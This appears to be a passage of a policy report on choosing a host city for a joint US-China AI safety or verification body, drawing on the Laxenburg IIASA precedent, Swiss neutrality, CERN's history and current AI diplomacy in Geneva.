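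| Singapore | No known signature | Founder; also signed the San Francisco Declaration | Founding member |

Austria is connected to Pax Silica only through the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU on June 25. Some member states also signed for themselves. Sweden's foreign minister did so in Houston in March, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026), and Finland, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands are on the June list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Austria is not on that list.

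Judged by these lists, Switzerland has kept the greatest distance from both powers' groups, and Singapore is the closest to the American side, despite its reputation for staying friendly with everyone. A Chinese official could reasonably prefer Geneva to Singapore for a body that held sensitive records.

The memberships deserve limited weight, however, because Pax Silica imposes no binding duties, and a country that makes and ships chips has commercial reasons to join a group about chip supply. We cannot infer from Singapore's signature whether it would refuse a Chinese engineer a visa or let American investigators into an international body's archives. We cannot infer this from the meetings in third countries listed earlier either, because they all took place before Pax Silica existed.

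Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and China accepted it as a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Beijing evidently does not treat membership of the American group as disqualifying, at least when it is recruiting. Under the American draft letter, however, membership of WAICO would be a reason to exclude a country. If Washington adopted that policy, a candidate host would lose more with the United States by joining WAICO than it has so far lost with China by joining Pax Silica. China could still hold Pax Silica membership against Singapore as a host, because handing over an inventory of chips takes more trust than recruiting a member.

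The letter also suggests that a new neutral body could run into difficulty if China joined before the United States had decided whether to. American officials might call the body "duplicative" too, and the host could have to choose between the two countries before the organization had opened. The host would be hard to accuse of disloyalty if the United States had helped to found the organization.

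### The city or the institution

In several cities, American officials have rejected global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected it at the UN in New York in September 2025, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reports. Trump took the same position in Shenzhen. When the UN held its first global AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

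Kratsios opposes bureaucracy and centralized control, the draft letter cites conflicting expectations, and the official who spoke to Reuters objected to WAICO as an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". None of these objections was about location. Moving WAICO from Shanghai to Geneva would not change its designer, members or voting rules, so it would probably not persuade the United States to join.

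Washington still accepts some international cooperation on AI. In the same week that Kratsios spoke at the UN, Trump promised an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that a State Department official still saw possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms". The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, agreed a joint statement on emerging technologies in September 2026. These cases suggest that Washington would be more likely to accept a body with one narrow technical job, checking compliance with an agreement the United States had itself signed, than a general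 regulator.

China wants the UN at the center of AI governance, but it has also created a separate organization, WAICO, based in China. This fits Johnson's finding that states usually prefer to be the host. Magliveras notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN, where Asian and African countries have many of the votes. He also argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules, so Beijing gives up little for now by supporting them. China's position slightly favors Geneva and Vienna, which already have UN headquarters, over Zurich and Singapore, but it does not commit China to accepting any particular body in either city.

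Both governments also appeal to national sovereignty, which either could use to keep a verification body's inspectors out of a data center, whichever city hosts the body. Kratsios told the UN that progress lies in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". China says in a position paper released in July 2026 that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty", according to The Next Web. Washington uses the principle to argue against global regulators, while Beijing uses it to defend each country's right to choose its own path.

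The choice of host city could still matter if both governments wanted the same institution. American officials have not had to say whether they would keep chip records in Shanghai, because they reject WAICO on other grounds, and Washington has not made China a comparable offer. So neither government has shown that it would accept an institution based in the other's territory.

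## The Cold War precedent: the East-West research institute at Laxenburg

In October 1972, scientific bodies from twelve countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). It is based in Laxenburg, a small town about 15 kilometers from Vienna. Systems analysis means building mathematical models of large, complex problems such as energy supply or acid rain. Researchers from both blocs worked on such problems together for the rest of the Cold War, and the institute is still running. It is the nearest precedent for an AI safety lab with American and Chinese staff. It also nearly lost both superpowers in 1982, for reasons that would apply more strongly to an AI lab.

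*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes the negotiations in detail. McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents, so his favorable judgments deserve somewhat less weight.

### How Laxenburg won

The idea for the institute came from President Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966, as one of several gestures to build bridges to the Soviet bloc. Riska-Campbell's *Managing Systemic Convergence* traces this policy to national security calculations. Johnson gave the project to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who by then ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Kosygin.

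Vienna started as a weak candidate. In 1967 people in Western capitals told Bundy's team that Vienna and other neutral places lacked the range and concentration of intellectual resources an institute would need. The White House did not object to London or Paris, and American negotiators pushed for those two cities for several years. When Bundy's team asked American academics in 1969 where they would be willing to work, Vienna ranked very low, though McDonald cites only four replies. That summer Bundy and Gvishiani agreed in Moscow to put the institute in Britain.

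The British plan did not last. McDonald's documents show that Gvishiani's team was pressing for Vienna in May 1970. The Soviets liked Vienna's neutrality, but they also listed its closeness, low cost of living, cultural life, other international organizations and rarity of strikes, as well as the premises and tax breaks Austria was offering. In his 1992 talk *Founding of institute*, Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who took part in the talks and became the institute's first director, blames Britain's expulsion of about a hundred Soviet diplomats, which froze relations between the two countries. His explanation is incomplete, because the expulsions came only in 1971.

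Italy, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland also offered to host the institute, but by October 1971 only Austria and France were left. France proposed a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, with historic rooms and tapestries. When the visitors asked whether they could put up blackboards and install computers, they were told nothing could be changed. Renovation costs kept rising, and France withdrew the site early in 1972, then offered to build something new in Lyon or Marseille. Austria's palace at Laxenburg was dilapidated, and Raiffa, who sat on the site committee, remembered the choice as close.

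Tax law decided the choice of Austria over France. The institute wanted exemption from taxes and customs duties, which Austria was ready to give. France could match this only through a treaty between governments. The United States and West Germany would not sign one because East Germany, which neither recognized, was going to have a member organization in the institute. The French suggested that Poland and Italy sign a treaty and let the others benefit from it. According to Raiffa, West Germany refused even this until France offered it better terms in unrelated trade talks.

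That summer, Raiffa thought he was going to France and began studying French. McDonald found that Gvishiani and the chief American negotiator had been close to agreeing on Vienna since March but had kept this quiet to preserve their bargaining position. In September the site committee chose Laxenburg in a divided vote because it was cheaper and needed no treaty.

Neutrality therefore helped Austria but was not required. Moscow had accepted Britain, a NATO member, in 1969, and neutral Switzerland did not reach the final round. But the British site depended on relations between London and Moscow. When those broke down, the site became unusable, and an institute already open there would have been in serious trouble.

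### Why the members were academies

Gvishiani wanted East Germany in the institute because membership would raise East Germany's standing. Bundy and Gvishiani avoided the problem of diplomatic recognition by making the institute nongovernmental. Its members were bodies such as the American National Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and West Germany's Max Planck Society. Governments still provided the money; in the United States, the National Science Foundation, a government agency, funded the academy, which then paid the dues.

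Chancellor Willy Brandt of West Germany later said he would have accepted East Germany even in an intergovernmental institute, so making the institute non-governmental may not have been necessary. But doing so also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the matter, which gave Gvishiani more freedom, and it let negotiators try out proposals without committing their governments.

Taiwan could raise a similar difficulty for an AI lab, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but China objects to its joining organizations of states. Membership through academies would be one way to include Taiwan's scientists.

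The negotiators agreed orally that the director would be an American and the chairman of the governing council a Soviet, but left this out of the written record of their 1969 meeting. At Gvishiani's suggestion, English was the only official language. The 1971 draft charter let the council decide by simple majority if three-quarters of the founding members were in favor. With twelve founders, that meant nine, so either the five from the Soviet bloc or the seven others could block a decision. Raiffa could remember only one real vote, on the site. On everything else, the council negotiated until it had a text that all members could sign.

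The founders planned a budget of about $3 million a year, with the United States and the Soviet Union each paying a third. The other members split the last third equally, so Bulgaria paid as much as Japan. Raiffa recalled an American offer of $2 million a year, but he was probably thinking of later dues, since the American embassy in Vienna put the 1973 payment at $1 million.

Equal control could be clumsy. At first every check Raiffa wrote needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, and paying out $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation helped by giving him a $300,000 discretionary fund, which he spent first and justified to the council afterwards. An AI lab would need to buy computing equipment quickly, and could not if every purchase required signatures from both Washington and Beijing.

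### What Austria paid for

Austria supplied the palace, a former Habsburg summer residence that had fallen into disrepair during and after the Second World War. The renovation ran from 1972 to 1981, according to IIASA, although researchers occupied most of the building in 1973. The International Atomic Energy Agency, already in Vienna, lent temporary offices and staff.

Austria did not keep some of its other promises. The government had offered the director an apartment in another of Laxenburg's castles, then found that its education ministry had already committed the building. It promised tennis courts, a swimming pool and a sauna instead, but dropped the promise when Austrian universities asked why they were not getting any. Austria joined as a member in 1973 and was supposed to pay no dues for three years, but it paid them out of embarrassment. Raiffa used his discretionary fund to build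 some tennis courts, partly to secure the institute's claim to the land.

### Getting good people to Laxenburg

The Americans who doubted Vienna had some reason for their doubts. Shortly before the decision, the National Academy of Sciences asked American scientists to choose between Austria and France. The result was close, but many who preferred France said they would not go to Austria at all. Raiffa attributes this to a perception of anti-Semitism in Austria, which worried Jewish scientists in particular.

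Raiffa's main answer was to offer short appointments. Most lasted one or two years, occasionally four or five, and none were permanent. On a short contract, a professor could come on sabbatical and keep a job at home. Raiffa doubted that good Western researchers would settle in Laxenburg permanently. He also could not judge in advance which Eastern candidates would work out, and every permanent Western appointment would have required an Eastern one to balance it. The plan was to start with 60 to 80 senior scientists and grow to 100 or perhaps 200.

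The early recruits included George Dantzig, who had developed the standard method of linear programming, and the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Each recruit made the next easier to attract, and several of the senior people brought their best students. The salary scale followed levels in France, Italy and West Germany. It was generous enough by British standards to help attract British specialists but too low for Americans, so the NSF funded supplements to selected American salaries. Eastern researchers needed less persuading because the institute offered them more money, more freedom and a chance to see the West.

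The members took longer to agree on how to recruit Soviet scientists. Western members insisted that the director, Raiffa, approve everyone a country sent, while the Soviets wanted to choose their own people. After six months of argument, they agreed that the Soviets would submit long lists of names and extend a list if Raiffa found nobody suitable on it. By the end of his three-year term, he no longer had to choose from lists. National institutes elsewhere were still reluctant to release their best people, so his successor, Roger Levien, invited their directors to Laxenburg to see what they might gain.

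In 1977 Levien added a summer program for young scientists. It began with ten participants and had 52 in 2026, according to IIASA (2026).

The institute's research was good enough to keep people coming. A project on the spruce budworm, an insect that destroys North American forests, influenced later thinking about how to manage natural resources. From 1986, European governments used the institute's acid rain model as the main scientific basis for negotiating cuts in air pollution. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, met at Laxenburg in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together there.

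The political results are harder to find. McDonald judges the institute a success at building bridges, mainly because scientists from both sides worked together for so long without much government interference. But he reports little evidence that their better understanding of each other reached policymakers. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's former chief scientific adviser and one of the founders, wrote in 1988 that "so far there is little to boast about" on East-West understanding.

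### The spying case and the American withdrawal

The founders expected spies. They left hiring to the director partly to make it harder for intelligence services to place someone, and they ruled out confidential research so that there would be nothing secret to find. Raiffa went further by keeping no confidential files, never locking his office, and tolerating staff he suspected of working for intelligence services, to the dismay of American officials. McDonald thinks the Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen.

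In 1981 a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, had helped spy on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home.

The Reagan administration was already trying to end American funding. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), an October memo from its director to the Secretary of State, gave only budgetary reasons for stopping support after 1982. But the director was replying to a classified memo on the same subject, so money may not have been the whole reason. Reagan was franker with Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, in a letter of March 20, 1982, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* folder. He complained that the Soviets and East Europeans had used the institute to reach Western scientists,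 techniques and data banks without offering anything comparable. He also cited the espionage case and the repression in Poland, which had nothing to do with the institute.

The evidence on spying is still disputed. The National Academy of Sciences read the classified papers and thought it should remain a member of the institute. Some people who know the record told McDonald that it fully justified the withdrawal, while others told him it was an embarrassment to American intelligence.

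The academy left at the end of 1982, but American membership survived because the government had never held it. Former directors and other supporters found a replacement, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Massachusetts, which took over on January 1, 1983. It raised $1.15 million from foundations and companies that year, 57% of what it owed, and the council tolerated the shortfall. Britain dropped out when the Royal Society left and no replacement could find the money.

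The Soviet Union nearly left as well. Officials in Moscow saw no reason to pay if the United States did not, and they had decided to withdraw before Gvishiani organized a campaign to reverse the decision. The campaign succeeded after his superior persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB. The institute therefore survived partly because of its legal form and partly because of Gvishiani's connections.

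American officials were still worried about technology transfer in 1986, when the NSF wanted to give the institute $500,000. An intelligence assessment warned that the Soviets might gain access to advanced American information and supercomputers, and that some of the modeling could have military uses. It added that the way the institute was organized made it impossible to deny them this access.

The embassy in Vienna was less worried, according to an April 1986 cable in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* folder. It accepted that there had once been grounds for concern, because in the 1970s the institute had bought a state-of-the-art VAX computer and developed ways to connect Eastern machines to Western ones. By 1986 the VAX was out of date, and East Europeans had similar machines elsewhere. The institute could also detect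 heavy use of American databases from its itemized telecommunications bill, and it had refused to help East Germany obtain IBM personal computers. The National Security Council, the White House's foreign-policy staff, still rejected the grant in March 1987, though it approved some later ones.

The US government changed its position only as the Cold War ended. In a White House memo of January 4, 1990, titled *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, the national security adviser told departments that President George H. W. Bush had found the institute's work useful and that the intelligence agencies saw no current security concerns.

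### American and Chinese members today

American and Chinese bodies both belong to the institute now. The American member is the NSF, according to IIASA's *United States of America* page. Bureauify's *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* lists an NSF award of $4,190,400 to cover five years of dues. That is about $840,000 a year, less than half the $1.92 million that the Soviet member paid in 1982, even before adjusting for inflation. IIASA counted 57 staff members from the United States between 2021 and 2025.

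China took longer to join. In 1986 it was already paying for a study of its coal-mining provinces, but institute staff told the embassy that its membership was delayed because Chinese institutions could not agree on which of them should be the member. IIASA now lists the National Natural Science Foundation of China as the Chinese member. In its latest annual report, IIASA (2026) welcomes China's decision to double its contribution starting in 2026 as important support for the institute's financial stability.

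The American and Chinese governments already help fund the research institute at Laxenburg, in neutral Austria. This is better evidence than any summit that they find Austria acceptable, because it involves permanent offices and annual payments. The evidence is limited, though, since neither government has much to fear from a study of droughts or aging populations. The American and Chinese members are also both state funding agencies, so either government could probably leave more easily than Reagan could. If China's share of the budget grows while America's stays small, American critics may start to question whose interests the institute serves.

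### What an AI safety lab could copy

An AI lab could borrow much of the institute's design. Short contracts would suit researchers who do not want to leave the main centers of AI for long. Salary supplements could narrow the gap with industry pay, though they would have to be very large. Dividing the top posts and giving each side a veto would reassure both governments. Including other member countries would give the lab a better chance of surviving if the United States or China stopped paying.

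Private money would be a weaker safeguard for an AI body than it was for the institute in 1983. The institute's whole budget in 1985 was 160 million Austrian schillings, about $10 million at the embassy's exchange rate. A few foundations would struggle to replace a government's share of an AI lab's data center costs.

The institute's openness is the hardest part to copy. It could leave its doors unlocked because it had chosen subjects with no secrets, and its council avoided even mildly political ones. In 1974 the council rejected a summer exercise on the economics of seabed mining because governments were negotiating the law of the sea. Gvishiani also kept population off the early program because he expected it to cause trouble at home. Raiffa's policy of tolerating suspected spies would be reckless at a safety lab with access to unreleased AI models, because the lab would hold some of the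 most valuable commercial secrets in the world and both governments regard its subject as a matter of national security.

Companies would also be reluctant to support a joint AI lab, which would need their models as well as their money. When the institute tried to sell research to industry in the 1980s, it found that firms did not want to pay for studies whose results they could not keep to themselves.

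Export controls would be a problem from the start. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might not join unless the institute was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets dropped the matter. The institute could manage with ordinary computers, but a lab doing large-scale AI research would need advanced chips. Washington would have to decide whether to let Chinese staff in Austria use chips that it would not let them rent from China.

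The precedent therefore fits a narrower kind of AI lab that works only on publicly available models and publishes everything it finds. Such a lab could develop better ways to test models, while national institutes tested unreleased ones separately. This would remove most of the secrets, but much of the suspicion might remain, since the White House rejected the 1987 grant even though the computer at Laxenburg was out of date.

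## Geneva: the UN's European seat under Swiss neutrality

Switzerland offered to host the East-West institute but did not reach the final round. The loss did it little harm because Geneva already had CERN and the United Nations' main European office. The city now has more diplomats than any of the other candidates. Geneva's weaknesses are less well known. Swiss neutrality covers little of what the United States and China disagree about, and the UN agencies in Geneva have lost much of their American funding.

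### What neutrality requires

The European powers recognized Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and the Swiss constitution has mentioned it since 1848. The constitution directs the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality but does not list it among the country's purposes. Its drafters saw neutrality as a way to stay independent, so the government has much room to decide what neutrality requires in a given year.

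Switzerland's legal duties as a neutral state are narrow and come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026) lists the main ones. Switzerland must stay out of wars between other states, give neither side military support and keep both off its territory. It must also treat both sides equally in private exports of military equipment. In return, the warring states must not violate its territory. The duties do not apply to civil wars or to operations that the UN Security Council has authorized.

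The Swiss call everything else the policy of neutrality, meaning the steps a government chooses to take to make its neutrality predictable and believable to other states. This includes economic sanctions, which the government decides on case by case, according to how it reads the international situation.

As long as the United States and China are at peace, the law of neutrality has almost no bearing on their dispute. Switzerland could copy every American restriction on chip sales to China without breaking the Hague rules, though doing so would damage its reputation in Beijing. A war between the two countries over Taiwan would bring Switzerland's duties under those rules into force. It would then be awkward for the Swiss government if a lab in Geneva were doing work that either army could use, so the government would have good reason to insist on purely civilian research from the start.

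### Sanctions on Russia and the vote of 2026

The best recent test of the policy came on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the Swiss government announced that it would follow the European Union's sanctions. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* describes Switzerland as having "largely adopted" the sanctions because the attack broke international law. The government still kept to its legal duties by sending no weapons and refusing to let Germany and Denmark pass on Swiss-made ammunition and vehicles to Ukraine, which annoyed both countries.

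Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries in March 2022. In August it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, a service neutral states traditionally provide when two countries have cut diplomatic relations. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could not act as an intermediary.

Russia applied this judgment selectively. Switzerland continued to represent Russia's interests in Georgia and Georgia's in Russia, as it has since 2009. Russian diplomats stayed at the UN office in Geneva, and Russian negotiators met Ukrainians and Americans in the city in February 2026. Switzerland lost a job as go-between because of the sanctions, but Russians were still willing to meet their opponents in Geneva.

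China has been less critical. It stayed away from a Ukraine peace conference that Switzerland held in June 2024, but it objected to Russia's absence. A month earlier, Chinese officials had come to Geneva for the first AI talks with the United States.

The sanctions also divided the Swiss. Right-wing campaigners, backed by the Swiss People's Party, gathered enough signatures to force a national vote on a stricter definition of neutrality. Their proposal would have barred sanctions against countries at war unless the UN had adopted them, except for measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was attacked or about to be attacked. On September 27, 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected it. According to the FDFA, Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality" and that current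 practice could continue.

The vote matters more to Beijing than it may appear. The United States and China can each veto UN sanctions, so under the rejected text Switzerland could not have imposed sanctions on either of them in a war over Taiwan. That would have been an unusually firm promise from a host state to both powers. Voters instead left the government free to sanction China as it had sanctioned Russia. Even if the text had passed, the promise would have covered only countries at war. The government would still have decided on peacetime chip controls, the most likely source of trouble for an AI body.

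### Pressure from both powers

So far, Switzerland has not treated China as it treated Russia. It recognized the People's Republic in January 1950, earlier than most Western states, and has had a free-trade agreement with it since 2014. When the EU sanctioned Chinese officials in 2021 over abuses in Xinjiang, Switzerland did not adopt the measures, which shows that it does not follow the EU automatically. But the EU has since listed Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry, and any such list that Switzerland adopts against Russia will also apply to Chinese firms.

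The United States has more leverage and has recently used it. In August 2025 it imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates for any country. It agreed that November to lower the rate to 15%, after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. The dispute was about trade, not neutrality, but an American administration could also use the threat of tariffs to press Switzerland to keep a Chinese engineer out of Geneva or to give it access to an international body's files.

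The United States also controls access to the best chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips those in the middle tier, including Switzerland, Austria and Singapore, could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. None of the three host states was among the closest allies in the top tier, so a lab in any of them would depend on American goodwill for its computing equipment.

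A Chinese official might also remember Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug that for decades sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. Journalists exposed the operation in 2020, and a parliamentary inquiry found later that year that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. China was never a customer. A verification body in Geneva would be wise to choose its own equipment and let the United States and China take it apart, though the case doesn't show that Switzerland would spy on an organization it hosts.

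### Diplomats, engineers and treaties

The UN office in Geneva occupies the old headquarters of the League of Nations, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization are nearby. About 180 states have permanent missions in the city, including the United States and China. These missions are a large advantage for a secretariat with a broad membership, because a small country could send a diplomat it already employs there. An agreement between the United States and China alone would benefit much less.

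Negotiations in Geneva are often highly technical. Governments meet there to discuss autonomous weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and most of the treaty banning nuclear tests in the city. But any of the Conference's 65 member states can block a decision, and the Conference has not produced a treaty since the 1990s.

Geneva also has a much better record as a place for negotiating agreements than for verifying them. Governments put the organization that inspects chemical plants in The Hague and the one that monitors for nuclear tests in Vienna. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva but no inspectors. If President Trump follows through on the AI verification system he promised for that convention, Geneva would be the natural place to run it, and the city might gain its first serious experience of verification.

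The most relevant agency in Geneva is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. A Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, led it from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, took over in 2023. The United States and China have thus each worked in the agency under a leader from the other country, which is rare among international bodies.

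In July 2026 the ITU also launched a commission of roughly 44 members, including heads of state and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, as Tanner and colleagues report. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which has little to do with testing frontier models. The ITU's own AI work consists mostly of conferences and voluntary standards, and it has no power to enter a data center. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026) describes Switzerland and the ITU as jointly promoting Geneva as a hub for AI diplomacy.

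### The first UN dialogue on AI

Geneva's largest test as a venue for AI was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on July 6 and 7, 2026. The UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States let the resolution through but spoke out at the Security Council that September, the day before the Dialogue's official launch.

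The Dialogue was impressively organized. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The hall offered interpretation in six languages, and delegates without seats could watch from overflow rooms. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, but 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ITU's AI summit opened in the same exhibition center as the Dialogue was ending, and a third UN conference ran in the city all week.

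White House adviser Katie Strickland led a working-level American delegation. She told the meeting that companies know where AI development is heading and governments do not. The transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records her view that voluntary cooperation between the two is the only approach to AI security fast enough to keep up. On relations with other countries, she spoke of sharing American technology with partners and of bilateral diplomacy. She gave no sign that Washington wanted the UN to do anything in particular.

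China put in more effort. Its industry minister, Li Lecheng, attended, and its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). Other speakers also voiced Chinese views. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of countries that China Daily identifies as co-chaired by China and Zambia, urged states not to use unilateral economic measures that break international law, which sounded a lot like a complaint about American export controls.

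China also gained an institution that week. A UN-backed network for teaching AI skills and sharing resources with developing countries opened in Geneva with signatures from 19 countries and organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). A center at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and helped coordinate the preparations. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network, named Germany, India, Japan and the European Union among its participants but not the United States. If the United States keeps sending advisers to these meetings while China sends ministers and founds networks, Geneva's AI institutions will gradually come to suit China, whatever the Swiss intend.

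A UN scientific panel told the Dialogue that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so an agreement among only the other 161 delegations would leave out most of the industry. Experts at a forum two weeks later, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems. They agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to succeed with American engagement.

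Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, reports from her notes as a participant that African delegates also complained about access. They said that high rates of visa refusal kept their experts out of international meetings on AI, and some proposed an "AI passport". Their complaint was not specifically about Switzerland. But Switzerland belongs to Europe's shared visa area, and a permanent body in Geneva would need a firm Swiss promise on visas for staff as well as diplomats.

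The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs and no binding commitments. The next session is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorized any after that. At a side event, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, called for steps toward an AI governance agency and argued that verification and neutral technical processes could help rebuild trust. Geneva would be an obvious candidate to host such an agency, but so far it has hosted only the Dialogue's first session.

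### The summit of June 2027

Geneva will host the next summit in the world AI series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, on June 21 and 22, 2027. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first summit, so the series is one of the few AI forums outside the UN that has included both countries from the start.

The Swiss government has planned cautiously. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two themes are AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and the conditions for developing and using it responsibly. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of organizing it at nearly 6 million francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out giving them any influence over the agenda or results. Richardson reports that the Swiss official Jorge Cancio asked people at the Dialogue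 to keep their expectations realistic and aim for small, steady steps.

The government chose Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the work. Her appointment suggests that the Swiss want the summit to draw on the city's scientists as well as its diplomats. It will also encourage those who hope for a "CERN for AI", although the published plans do not commit the summit to founding one.

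### How Geneva got CERN

CERN's founding is a useful guide to what such a lab would need. Seifert, a blogger who wants a CERN for AI in Europe and calls his history of the original close to propaganda, gives much of the credit to two physicists. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian, had given up fission research in 1942 to keep out of the war effort, and after the war he turned down a chair in Chicago because the secrecy there shocked him. Isidor Rabi, an American, put a resolution before UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in June 1950 to encourage regional laboratories.

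According to Seifert, the US government supported Rabi because a shared European laboratory would bring West Germany back into science and draw physicists away from weapons programs. The United States then stayed in the background and never became a member. This precedent suggests that Washington could help start an AI lab without running it, if American officials thought the lab would serve their interests. But in 1950 the United States was far ahead in nuclear physics and had little to fear from the Europeans, whereas it is more worried about Chinese AI.

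Denmark, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland all offered sites. The member states chose Geneva in October 1952 for its central location, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organizations already there. They seem to have agreed on a city fairly quickly, whereas the founders of the Laxenburg institute bargained for years over theirs.

Communists in the canton of Geneva then collected signatures for a ban on the laboratory, arguing that it would endanger Swiss neutrality and expose the city to nuclear risks. In June 1953 voters decided in the laboratory's favor by 16,539 to 7,332. This risk is particular to Switzerland, where citizens can force a ballot on matters that a government elsewhere would settle in private. Opponents of a large AI lab could campaign on many issues, including its electricity use and fear of what it might build. But winning a vote would help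 the lab, because its legitimacy would no longer rest on one government's promise.

CERN's members signed its convention the following month, committing the laboratory to "no concern with work for military requirements" and to making its results generally available. The two rules support each other, since an organization that publishes its results is a poor place to develop a weapon. They also made it easier for a neutral country to host CERN. An AI lab could adopt the same wording, but it would be harder to apply. A method for finding dangerous capabilities in a model can be useful to a defense ministry as well as a safety researcher, and publishing it would make it available to both.

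### How CERN broke with Russia

CERN worked with Soviet institutes from the 1960s on, even during the worst periods of the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status, and in December 2023 it decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse on November 30, 2024. This affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes, some of whom stayed in the experiments by moving to institutes in other countries. CERN kept its links with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

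Many Russian physicists lost access to CERN when its council declined to renew an agreement with Russia. Switzerland had one vote among the council's 23 members, most of them in NATO, and the exclusion did not require the Swiss government to refuse visas or search offices.

For China this is probably the most important fact about Geneva. A Chinese official considering an AI lab there should worry less about the Swiss than about who else would have a vote. Russia was only a partner and had no say in the decision. China would be better placed as a full member, but if European and American allies had a majority, they could still isolate it. Washington would have the same objection to a body with WAICO's membership. The founders of the Laxenburg institute dealt with this by giving each bloc a veto, and an AI lab in Geneva would need at least that much protection against expulsion.

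The United States and China both already play a modest role in CERN. The United States is an observer, and researchers from American and Chinese universities work together on experiments at CERN's main particle collider. They can do so because their governments see little military value in the results.

### The American retreat

President Trump has told officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others, according to Nextgov. This has affected Geneva more than most cities. The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The same month, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organizations, including the UN's trade and development body and the International Trade Centre, both in Geneva. The ITU was not on the list. The United States has evidently been more willing to leave bodies it considers political or wasteful than one that sets standards its companies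 depend on, which is mildly encouraging for a technical AI body.

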